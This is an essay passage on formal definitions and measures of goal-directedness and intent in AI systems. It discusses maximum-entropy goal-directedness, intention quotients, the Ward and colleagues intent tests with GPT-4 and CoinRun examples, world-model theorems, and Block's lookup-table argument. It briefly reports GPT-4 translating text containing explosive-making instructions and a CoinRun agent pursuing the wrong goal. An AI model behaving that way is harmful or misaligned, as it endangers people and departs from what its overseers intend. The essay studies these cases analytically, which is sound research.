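MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, avoid the trivial goals in another way, by letting the investigator leave the system's own actions out of the utility function. The function can then depend on where the robot ends up or whether it has the parcel, but not on whether it took the actions listed in the table. They define a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that its decisions can be predicted by assuming it optimises that function.

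They don't require perfect optimisation, since a clumsy mouse can still want cheese. For each average score that some policy could achieve, they take the most random policy that achieves it. This produces a family of model policies, from pure chance up to perfect pursuit, that assume as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does. They choose the member of the family that best predicts the system's decisions and calculate how far it improves on a random guess:

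MEG(π, U) = max over π′ of E [ Σ ( log π′(d | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. π is the system's policy, U is the utility function, and π′ ranges over the family of model policies for U. For each decision, d is the action the system takes, s is what it observes beforehand, and k is the number of actions available. The first logarithm is the model policy's score for its prediction, and the second is the score for a random guess. Σ adds up the differences over all decisions in a run, and E averages this sum over the runs that π produces.

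In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, a mouse stands in the middle of a small grid with cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. It goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The model policy that best predicts the mouse does so too, and scores 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, which is −0.50 in natural logarithms. A random guess between the two directions scores log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese and a mouse that always runs away from it both get 0.69, the highest value possible for one choice between two actions, although MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give cases like the second a minus sign.

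The corridor can be set up in the same way. The robot starts in cell 3, has to step left or right once, and succeeds if it reaches the parcel's cell. The formula then gives these values for goal-directedness towards the parcel:

| Robot | Parcel always in cell 4 | Parcel in cell 2 or 4, equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Full table | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Restricted table | 0.69 | 0 |
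| Steps towards the parcel 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Steps at random | 0 | 0 |

The planner and the full table get the same value everywhere, as they would on any measure that depends only on policy. The restricted table gets the maximum value as long as the parcel stays on the right. When the parcel can be on either side, the robot reaches it half the time, and the hypothesis that the robot wants the parcel predicts its behaviour no better than chance.

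MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their measure covers the situations that a system actually meets, and two almost identical policies can get very different values if an early difference takes them to different places. Rohin Shah made a related complaint about Dennett's rule in a comment on jbkjr's essay. Arguments about the danger of AI predict what a system will do in circumstances that nobody has observed. If being an agent only means that the intentional stance has predicted the system well so far, Shah argued, one still needs a reason to expect it to go on doing so. jbkjr agreed that this would take further assumptions about how the system works. (Tests that change the environment on purpose supply part of the missing evidence.)

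MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system has zero goal-directedness towards anything it cannot affect. Dennett's lectern scores zero for the simpler reason that it has only one available action. This means k is 1, so a random guess is always right and no hypothesis about the lectern's desires can improve on it. A thermostat that switches a boiler on in the cold and off in the warmth would score very highly, since it has two options and the hypothesis that it wants a certain temperature predicts which it takes. Anyone who wants to exclude thermostats needs a further condition, such as Bennett's.

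Success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing a goal when the goal is easy, because more policies would do well. In one experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used a grid of 4 by 10 squares with a cliff along the top, a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it, and a goal in the far corner. They widened the goal from one square to as many as four and calculated the best policy each time. The wider the goal, the lower the policy's goal-directedness towards it. But when an algorithm searched for the utility function that fitted best, the measured goal-directedness stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed at those squares alone.

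### The missing cheese and the black hole

Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. Their first example is a mouse in a grid without cheese. Either it has no best strategy for getting cheese or all strategies are equally good, so wandering at random looks the same as searching. They conclude that the definition is too permissive. The proof about influence gives this mouse a value of zero, but they reply that zero is also the highest value any behaviour could get there, so all behaviours count as equally directed at the cheese.

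This objection seems to misread the measure. A value of zero means that the hypothesis about cheese predicts nothing, which is true whatever the mouse does. A better objection is that a mouse that loves cheese and one that is indifferent to it get the same value in an empty grid. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, but they describe their measure as one of evidence and write that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. Someone who defines intent by the whole policy can also point out that the two mice would behave differently if there were cheese.

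In a second case, a black hole replaces the cheese. The mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random behaviour is again as good as any other. Rajcic and Søgaard are unsure whether the result about influence applies, because the mouse's choices lead to different states, even if all of them have the same utility. But the value is zero by definition, without that result. If every policy achieves the same utility, the most random policy that achieves it chooses uniformly at random, and the family of model policies contains only that policy.

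In this case, measured goal-directedness depends heavily on what the investigator records. It is zero if she records only whether the mouse falls in. But if she records where the mouse is after its first step, a mouse that always sets off to the left is maximally goal-directed towards the left side of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues list this dependence as a limitation of their work. At the extreme, if the utility function can refer to a system's actions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards doing what it does. They therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces would reveal little.

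Rajcic and Søgaard's most serious objection concerns how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Adding a condition to a goal produces another goal, and they see no general way to determine which of the two a system has. The full table has the same problem. The planner would have given the same 50 answers whether the parcel was worth 5 points or 5,000, so the table doesn't show how much its robot "wants" the parcel.

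One of MacDermott and colleagues' theorems makes the difficulty worse. If a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, and has no other connection with the distant outcome, it is at least as goal-directed towards the nearer outcome as towards the distant one. They welcome this because an investigator need not look far into the future to find evidence of a goal. But Anscombe's man at the pump can poison the household only by refilling its water supply. By their measure, he would be at least as goal-directed towards the refilling as towards the poisoning, whereas a court would ask about the poisoning.

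Other agents make a system's goals even harder to infer. When two mice compete for the cheese and watch each other, one that moves away from it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the calculation soon becomes intractable if each mouse has to reason about the other's reasoning. They reject probing a system's internals as a solution and recommend studying behaviour in simulations of many agents instead. In their view, a measurement reveals a relation between a system and the framework used to model it, not a property of the system itself.

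Dennett can accept most of this. In 1981 he rejected the suggestion that belief is in the eye of the beholder, but he didn't claim that every question about beliefs has an answer. In "Real Patterns" he allows that two people could interpret the same woman differently, each predict her well over the years, and disagree about important cases, with no deeper fact to settle which of them has her real beliefs. Both interpretations pick out real patterns, and predictions based on either will do better than chance. Likewise, there may be no fact about whether the table's robot wants the parcel a little or a lot, but there can still be a fact about whether "It wants the parcel" predicts its moves better than "It wants to reach cell 1".

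MacDermott and colleagues have a similar reply. The value of their measure depends on which outcome and environment the investigator chooses, but once she has fixed these, anyone who does the calculation correctly gets the same number. Rajcic and Søgaard allow for this reply, since they are willing to treat such measures as useful tools if the people who use them state their assumptions. Their criticism applies most strongly to the open question "What does this system want?", where the investigator's choice of variables can decide the answer. A regulator who suspects that a recommender is making people anxious has a narrower question, because she has already chosen the outcome. She can compare how well the goal of making people anxious and other possible goals predict what the recommender shows.

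## Testing for intent by changing the environment

A goal can fit everything a system has done so far but stop fitting when its environment changes. Rohin Shah illustrated this in 2018 with two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One takes the board and the rules as input and uses minimax, a search for the move that leads to the best result against an opponent who plays perfectly. The other looks up its move in a table with an entry for every position. The two programs play identically under the usual rules. If the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, but the table program loses to almost anybody.

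Shah thought that the minimax program looks as if it is trying to win and that the table does not. On his account, people who call a system goal-directed are predicting how it will act in new circumstances. They name a goal, work out what would best achieve it in those circumstances, and expect the system to do that. He excluded contrived goals such as "carry out this exact policy", though he admitted he had no theory of where to draw the line.

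The two programs in the example never had the same policy, so the example doesn't prove that the inner process matters. The minimax program takes the rules as an input and the table doesn't, just as the corridor's planner can take a new step penalty and the full table can't. Adding a column to the table to show which of the two sets of rules applies would make the players match again. Such tests compare what systems would do, so a behavioural definition can use them.

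### Whether equal behaviour means equal goal-directedness

Adam Shimi defended the behavioural position in an online exchange with Richard Ngo. He wanted to count two systems as equally goal-directed if they behave the same way. Facts about source code or wiring can help people predict what a system will do in cases they haven't seen, but for Shimi they aren't part of what goal-directedness is.

Ngo doubted that anyone could build two generally intelligent systems that behave identically unless both did basically the same thinking. An infinite lookup table would be an exception in principle, but he thought arguments about infinite cases often mislead people about finite ones. He compared Shimi to someone who interrupts a rocket engineer to point out that an engine and a door handle would have the same length if both travelled at the speed of light. The engineer needs a concept of length to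 make the parts fit, even if that concept doesn't work at light speed.

Ngo also mentioned AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go by searching through many possible continuations. One part of it, a network that judges positions, still plays well without the search. Ngo thought an observer would struggle to tell from the moves whether the full program or the network alone was playing, and that knowing which would be very useful for predicting moves on unfamiliar boards. But if knowing helps with unfamiliar boards, the two must play differently on some of them, so Shimi can give them different degrees of goal-directedness from their behaviour alone.

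Ngo's claim about cognition is false for small systems, since the corridor's planner, full table and three-line rule all compute the same policy in different ways. For general systems it is a conjecture, and neither man offered evidence for or against it. If it is true, a mechanistic definition will rarely distinguish between two general systems with the same policy, and the choice of definition will matter mostly for narrower systems.

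### The highest achievable probability

We can make "best achieves the goal" exact by comparing a system's policy with every other policy. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) do this in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, for cases where an autonomous system has caused harm and someone must decide whether it was acting towards that harm. They describe the world as a set of states and assign a probability to each action leading from one state to another. An event such as a collision is the set of states where it occurs. A system that knows its environment perfectly shows evidence of intending an event when no other policy would have a higher probability of reaching it.

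A table of optimal outputs passes this test by construction. With the planner, the robot gets the parcel with probability 1 from every cell, wherever the parcel lies. The full table takes the same actions, so it succeeds with the same probability, and the definition depends only on that probability.

Real systems rarely know their environment perfectly, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues also use a graded score:

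intention quotient = (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin)

P is the probability that the system reaches the event, and Pmax and Pmin are the highest and lowest probabilities that any policy could achieve. The difference between Pmax and Pmin is the scope of agency, which measures how much the system's choices matter. If the scope is small, the quotient means little, because the event was about equally likely whatever the system did.

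They tried the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road, with a parked truck blocking the view. The model has about 120,000 states. Along the original sequence of events the car's quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18, too low for any conclusion. So they generated variants of the scene with more or less ice, a more or less cautious pedestrian, and the truck there or not, until the average scope reached 0.5. A quotient of at least 0.75 then counted as evidence of intent, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. They compared three driving policies:

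| Car | Scenes analysed | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intent |
| B | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | not enough evidence |
| C | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intent |

*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) explains that the program for car A was written by hand to reach the end of the street and to hit the pedestrian if it got the chance, so the verdict on the car was right in one sense. Cano Córdoba claims only that such a policy shows evidence of intention, because the method doesn't model what the system believes or how it reasons, and a system that acted at random could pass by luck. He also defines a system as committed to an event if, from some moment on, the quotient stays high for as long as the event remains possible but not yet certain. The full table is committed to collecting the parcel by this definition,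 although it carries nothing over from one moment to the next.

The test makes two kinds of mistake in the corridor. When the penalty for a step rises to 3 points, the planner stops in cell 1, so its quotient for collecting the parcel is 0. The full table keeps walking and scores 1, so by this measure it shows more evidence of intending to get the parcel than the planner whose answers it stores. Cano Córdoba recognises that an agent may fall short of the best policy for a goal because it has other goals too, because its training ended early, or because its training used an inaccurate model of its environment.

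Side effects cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the robot's wheels scuff the floor whenever it moves. A robot that goes from cell 2 to cell 5 scuffs the floor with probability 1, the highest probability any policy can achieve. The test therefore gives as much evidence that the robot intends to scuff the floor as that it intends to collect the parcel.

### Guaranteeing the outcome

A different test separates intended outcomes from side effects. In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues propose that an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He would have no reason to light the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still light it if something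 else were certain to destroy the car. So he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would reach it.

The calculation for the corridor, with the robot in cell 2 and the parcel in cell 5, goes like this:

| What somebody guarantees | Points for going to the parcel | Points for staying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 | 0 |
| The robot gets the parcel | 7 | 10 |
| The floor gets scuffed | 7 | 0 |

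Going takes three steps, so it yields 10 − 3 = 7 points. If the robot will get the parcel either way, staying yields 10 points, which is more than going does. Collecting the parcel was therefore the robot's reason for going. If the floor will be scuffed either way, staying still yields nothing and going is still better, so the robot did not intend the scuffing.

The test also identifies means to an end. Suppose somebody guarantees that the robot will reach cell 5. A robot that never tries to move and just keeps trying to pick something up, which loses it no points, then gets the parcel and ends with 10 points. So the robot that walks intends both to reach cell 5 and to collect what is there, much as Anscombe's man intends both to refill the water supply and to poison the household.

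An agent may also have several reasons, none of them enough by itself. If cell 5 holds two parcels worth 5 points each, going still yields 7. Staying yields only 5 with one parcel guaranteed, but 10 with both guaranteed. Ward and colleagues therefore let an agent intend a set of outcomes together, provided that no smaller set would pass the test. Without that condition, a set containing the two parcels and the scuffed floor would also pass.

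The formal version uses a causal diagram. Its variables stand for the agent's decision, facts about the environment and the agent's utility, and its arrows show which variables influence which. If π is the policy that the agent follows, π̂ an alternative, U the utility and Y the set of outcomes, the main condition is:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y fixed at what π would have caused]

For the parcel, this means that 7 is no more than 10. Ward and colleagues call the definition subjective because the diagram represents the world as the agent believes it to be. They use an example from philosophy in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. Louis is so nervous that he loses control and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. On a correct diagram, running over the pedestrian achieves what Louis wants. On his own diagram, the pedestrian and the uncle are different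 people, so he didn't intend to kill either of them by losing control of the car.

Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner had used nearly the same comparison in 2018 to define an intention to influence something, such as whether a patient survives. They added that the intended outcome must be possible under the agent's policy and must be the best of the possible outcomes for the agent. Ward and colleagues give a counterexample in which a recommender scores points when a user watches. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive, and the user watches anything that suits her taste or is addictive. Sometimes she falls asleep with the app running, which earns the recommender the most points, but it cannot make her fall asleep. By the 2018 definition, the recommender intends only the "watching" that happens while she is asleep, because that is the best outcome, and does not intend the watching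 that it causes.

The newer definition gives the opposite answer in both cases. It no longer requires the best outcome, and it fixes outcomes only in chosen circumstances. On nights when the user will sleep through the film whatever the recommender shows, fixing the outcome makes no difference, so the smallest set of circumstances that passes the test excludes those nights. More generally, an agent never intends an outcome that it believes would occur under all of its policies.

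### From beliefs to behaviour

An outsider seldom knows what an AI system believes or values. The behavioural definition in *The Reasons that Agents Act* therefore leaves out utility and considers only whether the system changes its policy when somebody fixes the outcome. It represents the system by a policy oracle, which is a mapping from each intervention on the environment to the policy that the system would follow under it. With Γ for the policy oracle, M for the environment as it really is, and π for the policy Γ(M), the main condition becomes:

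Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M with Y fixed at what π causes)

As before, no smaller set may pass.

If the full lookup table's policy is all 50 rows together, changing the corridor never changes the policy. Getting a policy oracle from the table requires treating some columns as describing the intervention and the rest as describing what the robot sees as it moves. If the parcel's position and whether the robot has it describe the intervention, the 50 rows divide into ten lists of five. Each list gives the robot's moves from the five cells under one arrangement.

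Now somebody hands the parcel to the robot in cell 2. While the parcel lay in cell 5, the robot with the full table followed the list "right, right, right, right, pick up". With the parcel in hand, it follows a list that has "stop" in all five rows. Its policy has changed, so by the behavioural definition it intended to collect the parcel. The restricted table has only one list, so if the operator leaves its robot switched on, the robot carries its parcel down the corridor, tries to pick up another in cell 5, and fails the test. If somebody scuffs the floor in advance, both robots set off as usual, so neither intended the scuffing.

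The full table passes because "parcel in hand" is one of its columns. If somebody instead promises that a colleague will bring the parcel to the robot in a minute, a planner that receives this news stays where it is. The table has no column for promises, so it sends the robot off. The robot is guaranteed to have the parcel in both cases, but the table responds only when the parcel is already in hand.

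Theorem 14 in the paper by Ward and colleagues shows that the subjective and behavioural definitions agree under two assumptions. The first is that the policy oracle is robustly optimal, which means that it gives a policy with the highest expected utility under every intervention on the model. The second is that the system departs from its alternative policy only if it gains strictly more by doing so.

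The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the system has no subjective intention to cause Y, but switches from π to π̂ when somebody fixes Y at the value π would cause anyway. Without that intention, π in the original environment is worth more than π̂ with Y fixed. Fixing Y this way does not change the value of π, so π is also worth more than π̂ after the change, and a robustly optimal system would not have switched. A robot that stopped walking because the floor was already scuffed would make this mistake, giving up 7 points for nothing.

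Conversely, suppose the system has the subjective intention. If π̂ is strictly better once Y is fixed, a robustly optimal system has to switch to it. If π̂ is only equally good, the argument also needs the second assumption. For example, if steps were free, going to the parcel would yield 10, and so would staying put with the parcel guaranteed. This meets the subjective definition of intent, because staying has become just as good. But a robustly optimal robot could still walk, since it would lose nothing by doing so, and it would then fail the behavioural test for intent. The second assumption rules this out by requiring the robot to stay unless it gains by going.

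These are strong assumptions. An agent like Louis, with a false belief that matters to its choices, is not robustly optimal in the real environment, because under some intervention the belief will lead it to choose badly. The full table is robustly optimal only if its columns cover every change possible in the model. In such a model the theorem applies to both the table and the planner, but it shows less than the word "subjective" suggests. Both definitions refer to the same diagram, and the theorem shows that a calculation on the diagram gives the same results as experiments on the robot, not that the robot contains the diagram.

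### A coin, a banana and a translation

Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural definition on two kinds of trained system. One was agents that play CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player runs past obstacles to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues, and Rohin Shah and colleagues, studied such agents in 2022. When the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, the agent learned to run to the end. If the coin was then placed directly in front of it, the agent ignored the coin and ran on. Getting the coin was almost guaranteed, yet the agent didn't change its policy, so the coin had not been its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in many places didn't head for the end when a coin lay in front of it, so it passed the test for intending to get the coin.

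The agent that runs to the end resembles the corridor's restricted table, although it is a neural network and nobody wrote its answers down. The experiment uses a simplified version of the definition. The full version requires a search for the smallest set of outcomes that changes the policy, and Ward and colleagues say this search is infeasible in practice. The experiment does rule out the coin as a sufficient reason by itself.

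The other demonstrations used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and newer models have since overtaken. Each was a single exchange, with no measurement of how often GPT-4 replied that way, so they illustrate the test better than they describe the model. Ward and colleagues treated a change to the prompt as the intervention and counted the policy as changed if the reply differed in meaning.

In one exchange, a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided he wasn't allergic. By the behavioural definition, this change is evidence that GPT-4 intended its first reply to get him medical help.

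In another experiment, Ward and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana", and it answered a question about breakfast with hints about a long yellow fruit. The hints stopped when the user had already mentioned a banana. They continued when he had mentioned an apple instead, so mentioning just any fruit wasn't enough to stop them. Ward and colleagues also told the model that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It first steered him towards "monkey" and then, once he had said it, towards "banana", as one would expect if "monkey" was an intended means.

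The last case is harder to interpret. A user asked GPT-4 for an English translation of a French text that contained instructions for making the explosive C-4, and GPT-4 translated it. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. If the definition is applied mechanically, it implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him how to make an explosive, because it no longer translated it once that knowledge was guaranteed.

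Ward and colleagues offer two interpretations. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it. In that case, it would resemble Louis, who didn't know that the pedestrian was his uncle, and the definition would have wrongly ascribed an intention to it. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have recognised the instructions from the start, and the mention of C-4 may have shifted the balance between its trained goals of being helpful and being harmless. If so, they say, it may have taught the user intentionally.

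In a further intervention, the user could name the explosive and say that he does not know how to make it. If GPT-4 refused that request too, the name would explain the refusal and the user's knowledge would not, so the mechanical verdict would lose its support. But both readings predict this refusal, so it wouldn't decide between them. They differ over whether GPT-4 recognised the instructions while translating. Someone who defines intent by behaviour alone must either find another intervention that the two kinds of system would respond to differently, or say that their intent doesn't differ. Appealing to what the model recognised, as Ward and colleagues do, is natural, but it reintroduces the agent's own picture of the world into a definition designed to work without it.

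They acknowledge that the definition is also very broad, because it may lead us to ascribe intent to anything that adapts when somebody intervenes, such as a thermostat that stops heating a room guaranteed to be warm. They answer that ascribing intent is more appropriate the better a system can be modelled as a rational agent. This is a matter of degree, like the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, and they leave open how well language models can be modelled this way.

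### What can be recovered from a policy

The gap between the subjective and behavioural definitions would be smaller if an agent needed an accurate picture of the world to behave well under many interventions. Ward and colleagues cite a theorem to this effect from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024). Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all decision tasks of a certain kind, the optimal policies under a large enough set of interventions determine the causal model of the environment, and nearly optimal policies determine an approximate model.

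In a small example of the method, a shopkeeper fills the window each morning with either umbrellas or sunglasses and scores a point if the choice suits the weather. An experimenter makes it rain on a fraction q of days and leaves the other days alone. The shopkeeper knows q but not which days are which. A perfect shopkeeper switches from sunglasses to umbrellas when rain becomes more likely than not. If the switch comes at q = 2/7, an observer can infer that it rains on 30 per cent of the days when nobody interferes, because 2/7 + 5/7 × 0.3 = 0.5. In their proof, Richens and Everitt similarly find the mixtures of interventions at which the best decision changes, and use them to recover probabilities and causal links, including links between variables that the agent never observes.

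A lookup table could replace the shopkeeper. It would list "sunglasses" for values of q up to 2/7 and "umbrellas" for the rest. The observer could infer the 30 per cent from the table in the same way, although no row contains that figure.

The theorem doesn't cover the robot in the corridor. It assumes that the decision doesn't affect the parts of the environment that matter for the score, as when a shopkeeper's choice of window display doesn't affect the weather. But a robot's step changes its position. Richens and Everitt expect that the result can be extended to such cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs.

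A later theorem, in *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), does allow actions to have effects. It covers agents that accept many different goals as inputs. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between several such sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The method is to give the agent either-or goals and observe which option it chooses. Suppose a robot's wheels sometimes slip, so that a step right from cell 3 works with an unknown probability. An experimenter tells the robot to either switch on a red lamp and then succeed in at most *k* of 10 attempts at the step, or switch on a green lamp and then succeed in more than *k*. A competent agent chooses the option that is more likely to succeed. If the true probability is 0.8, the robot has a probability of about 0.68 of succeeding more than 7 times, so it chooses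 green when *k* is 7. Its probability of succeeding more than 8 times is only about 0.38, so it chooses red when *k* is 8. The experimenter can therefore estimate the probability as 0.8 from the switch at 8 out of 10.

The theorem limits the error of such estimates:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ is the estimate. The agent handles goals up to depth n, and its chance of achieving each of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. With P at 0.8, n at 101 and a perfect agent, the error is at most 0.057. If the agent succeeds only half as often as the best possible one, the error is still at most 0.08. So long-range competence reveals a lot about the environment even when the agent often fails. Short-range competence may reveal very little, since Richens and colleagues prove that nobody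 can derive useful limits on the probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals its next action must achieve.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent doesn't act at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends their theorem to agents that do, provided they succeed more than half as often as the best possible agent. Such an agent can choose randomly between the red lamp and the green, but only within limits. If δ is 0.2, it has to favour the likelier side once that side's probability exceeds 0.625, and an observer who sees the probabilities of its actions can tell which side it favours. Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that far fewer goals are enough. The number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n,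 but the number used in the new proof grows only singly exponentially.

These results defeat one objection to the lookup table, namely that it can't contain any knowledge of the world because it is only a list of actions. The procedure in Richens and colleagues takes nothing but the policy as its input. If somebody copied a sufficiently capable planner's answers into a table, with columns for all the goals and situations involved, the procedure would return the same model from the table as from the planner. (The corridor's full table is not capable enough to fall under the theorem. It accepts only one goal, and once its robot has the parcel there is no way back, whereas the theorem assumes that every state can be reached from every other.)

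For the same reason, the theorems can't show that either system uses a model. A reader could work out the moon's cycle from a printed tide table, but the table doesn't use the moon's position to produce its entries. Richens and colleagues call a policy informationally equivalent to a world model, and their proof supports that claim because the policy determines the model to within a known error. The proof doesn't show whether the system also represents the model and uses it to choose actions. The two claims are easy to confuse because researchers use the term "world model" for many things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists models that predict how an environment changes, models that generate video, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. In the theorems, the term means any sufficiently accurate estimate of the probabilities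 with which actions lead from one state to another.

The subjective definition has the same ambiguity. If an agent's subjective model is whatever model an observer can recover from its policy, then a sufficiently capable table has one too, and the definition no longer favours the planner. If the model has to help produce the action, then only the planner has one, even if both stop walking as soon as someone hands them the parcel.

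## Block's objection: the same behaviour without intelligence

If the table has a column for every change to the environment, no such change will make it behave differently from the planner. Anyone who still thinks only the planner has intent must hold that the process behind behaviour matters even where it makes no difference to the behaviour. The best-known argument of this kind is Ned Block's, which is about intelligence. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that converses sensibly by looking up its replies, and argues that the machine has no intelligence. Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason, not being cleverer than somebody else.

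### From a test to a capacity

Block first strengthens the definition he wants to refute. He starts with the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in separate rooms, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. If intelligence meant passing this test, it would depend on the judge. Some judges might reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd, and others trust almost anything. For example, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitates a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone types that her father is afraid of everybody, the program asks what else comes to mind when she thinks of her father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to the program in private.

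So Block drops the judge and lets the behaviourist assume that a sensible reply can be defined in some acceptable way. He also defines intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly, which an intelligent person still has when paralysed or when choosing to act stupid. This avoids the usual counterexamples to behaviourism. Hilary Putnam imagined people who feel pain but never show it, and one can also imagine actors who show pain perfectly without feeling any. But it is hard to see how anyone could pretend perfectly to be intelligent without being intelligent.

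The resulting definition counts a system as intelligent in conversation if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, including remarks nobody ever makes. The definition therefore covers the system's whole policy, as a behavioural definition of intent does.

### The machine

Block imagines a list of every conversation that two parties could type in an hour, taking turns of one sentence each. The list is finite because anyone can type only a limited number of different strings in that time. A large team of programmers goes through it and keeps the conversations in which the second party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might give the second party a definite character, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

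Suppose the judge types "Do you like cats?" The machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with this sentence, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, perhaps "Only other people's." If the judge asks why, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one at random and prints its fourth. Each search uses the whole conversation so far, so the machine can refer back to the cats forty minutes later. The rows of the corridor's full table, by contrast, record only the present situation. In another version, the programmers store the conversations as a tree, with one reply to each possible opening remark, one reply to each remark that could follow, and so on.

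Claude Shannon and John McCarthy raised the idea before Block, in the preface to *Automata Studies* (1956), a collection of papers they edited. They noted, as a drawback of Turing's test, that a machine with a complete dictionary of responses would pass without thinking in the usual sense of the word. Block turned this remark into a full argument, and other philosophers named his machine Blockhead. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, people often call Blockhead a decisive objection to the claim that the right behaviour is enough for having a mind.

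Block extends the idea from conversation to robots by arguing that a creature's possible sensory inputs can be finite too. He imagines Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send a series of pictures made of black and white dots. Nobody would call the Martians unintelligent for having such eyes, yet only finitely many series are possible in a given time. Programmers could in principle list them all and store a movement for each. The corridor's full table is a very small example of the same design.

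### The argument in premises

One can set out the argument like this:

1. If the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is enough for intelligence, then every possible system with that capacity is intelligent.
2. The machine that retrieves its replies is possible.
3. It would have that capacity.
4. It would not be intelligent.
5. So the capacity to reply sensibly to anything is not enough for intelligence.

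Premise 1 only spells out the definition. Premise 2 requires the machine to be logically possible, whether or not anyone could build it. Premise 3 follows from the way the programmers made the list. Block contrasts the machine with a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies when an intelligent person is at the other end. The radio doesn't have the capacity itself, because that person has to hear the questions, whereas the machine's programmers never hear them.

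Premise 4 rests on intuition alone. Block writes that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and expects anyone who knows how it works to agree. No behavioural test could support him, because the machine would pass it. David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson accept his verdict in *Four Challenges to Functionalism*, a chapter of their textbook on the philosophy of mind, and acknowledge that the verdict rests on intuition.

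Block also concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it, a doctrine he calls psychologism. This conclusion needs a further step, because something other than processing might explain why the machine isn't intelligent. Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, accepts premise 4 but argues that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour. He compares the machine to a man who recites love poetry while somebody whispers him the lines. One could say that such a man is repeating rather than answering, and that these are different behaviours even if the words are the same. But then an observer has to know where the words came from to identify the behaviour. This doesn't help a behaviourist about the corridor, who holds that two robots behave alike whenever they respond alike to every input.

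### Redefinition, prejudice and time

Block expects the complaint that he is giving "intelligent" a new meaning, since people normally judge intelligence by what someone can do. He answers with a chess story that a colleague told him was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. He waits for the first grandmaster's move, makes the same move against the second, and carries the second's reply back to the first board. He plays brilliantly, but he got the method from a comic book and his games tell us nothing about his intelligence. Block takes this to show that, on the ordinary concept, what a system can do may be misleading. (Although the story is about borrowed moves, he adds in a note that the machine would be no more intelligent if its list had come into existence by accident. What counts against it is how little processing it does.)

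The story supports a weaker claim than Block needs. Without both grandmasters Jones can't play, so he never had the capacity to play brilliantly against any opponent. His games show that a performance can mislead people about a capacity. Block needs a case where something has the capacity but lacks intelligence, and whether his machine is such a case is what's in dispute.

A second complaint is that Block favours human ways of thinking. Michael Dummett had written that a Martian or robot that behaved like a speaker would deserve credit for knowing the language, however different its mechanisms. Block partly agrees. He imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and make films that we enjoy. Psychologists then discover that Martian and human minds work by different methods. The difference is like that between a machine that draws inferences directly from English sentences and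 one that first translates them into a logical notation. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to call the Martians unintelligent for this reason. His doctrine rules out at least one kind of processing but doesn't require any particular kind.

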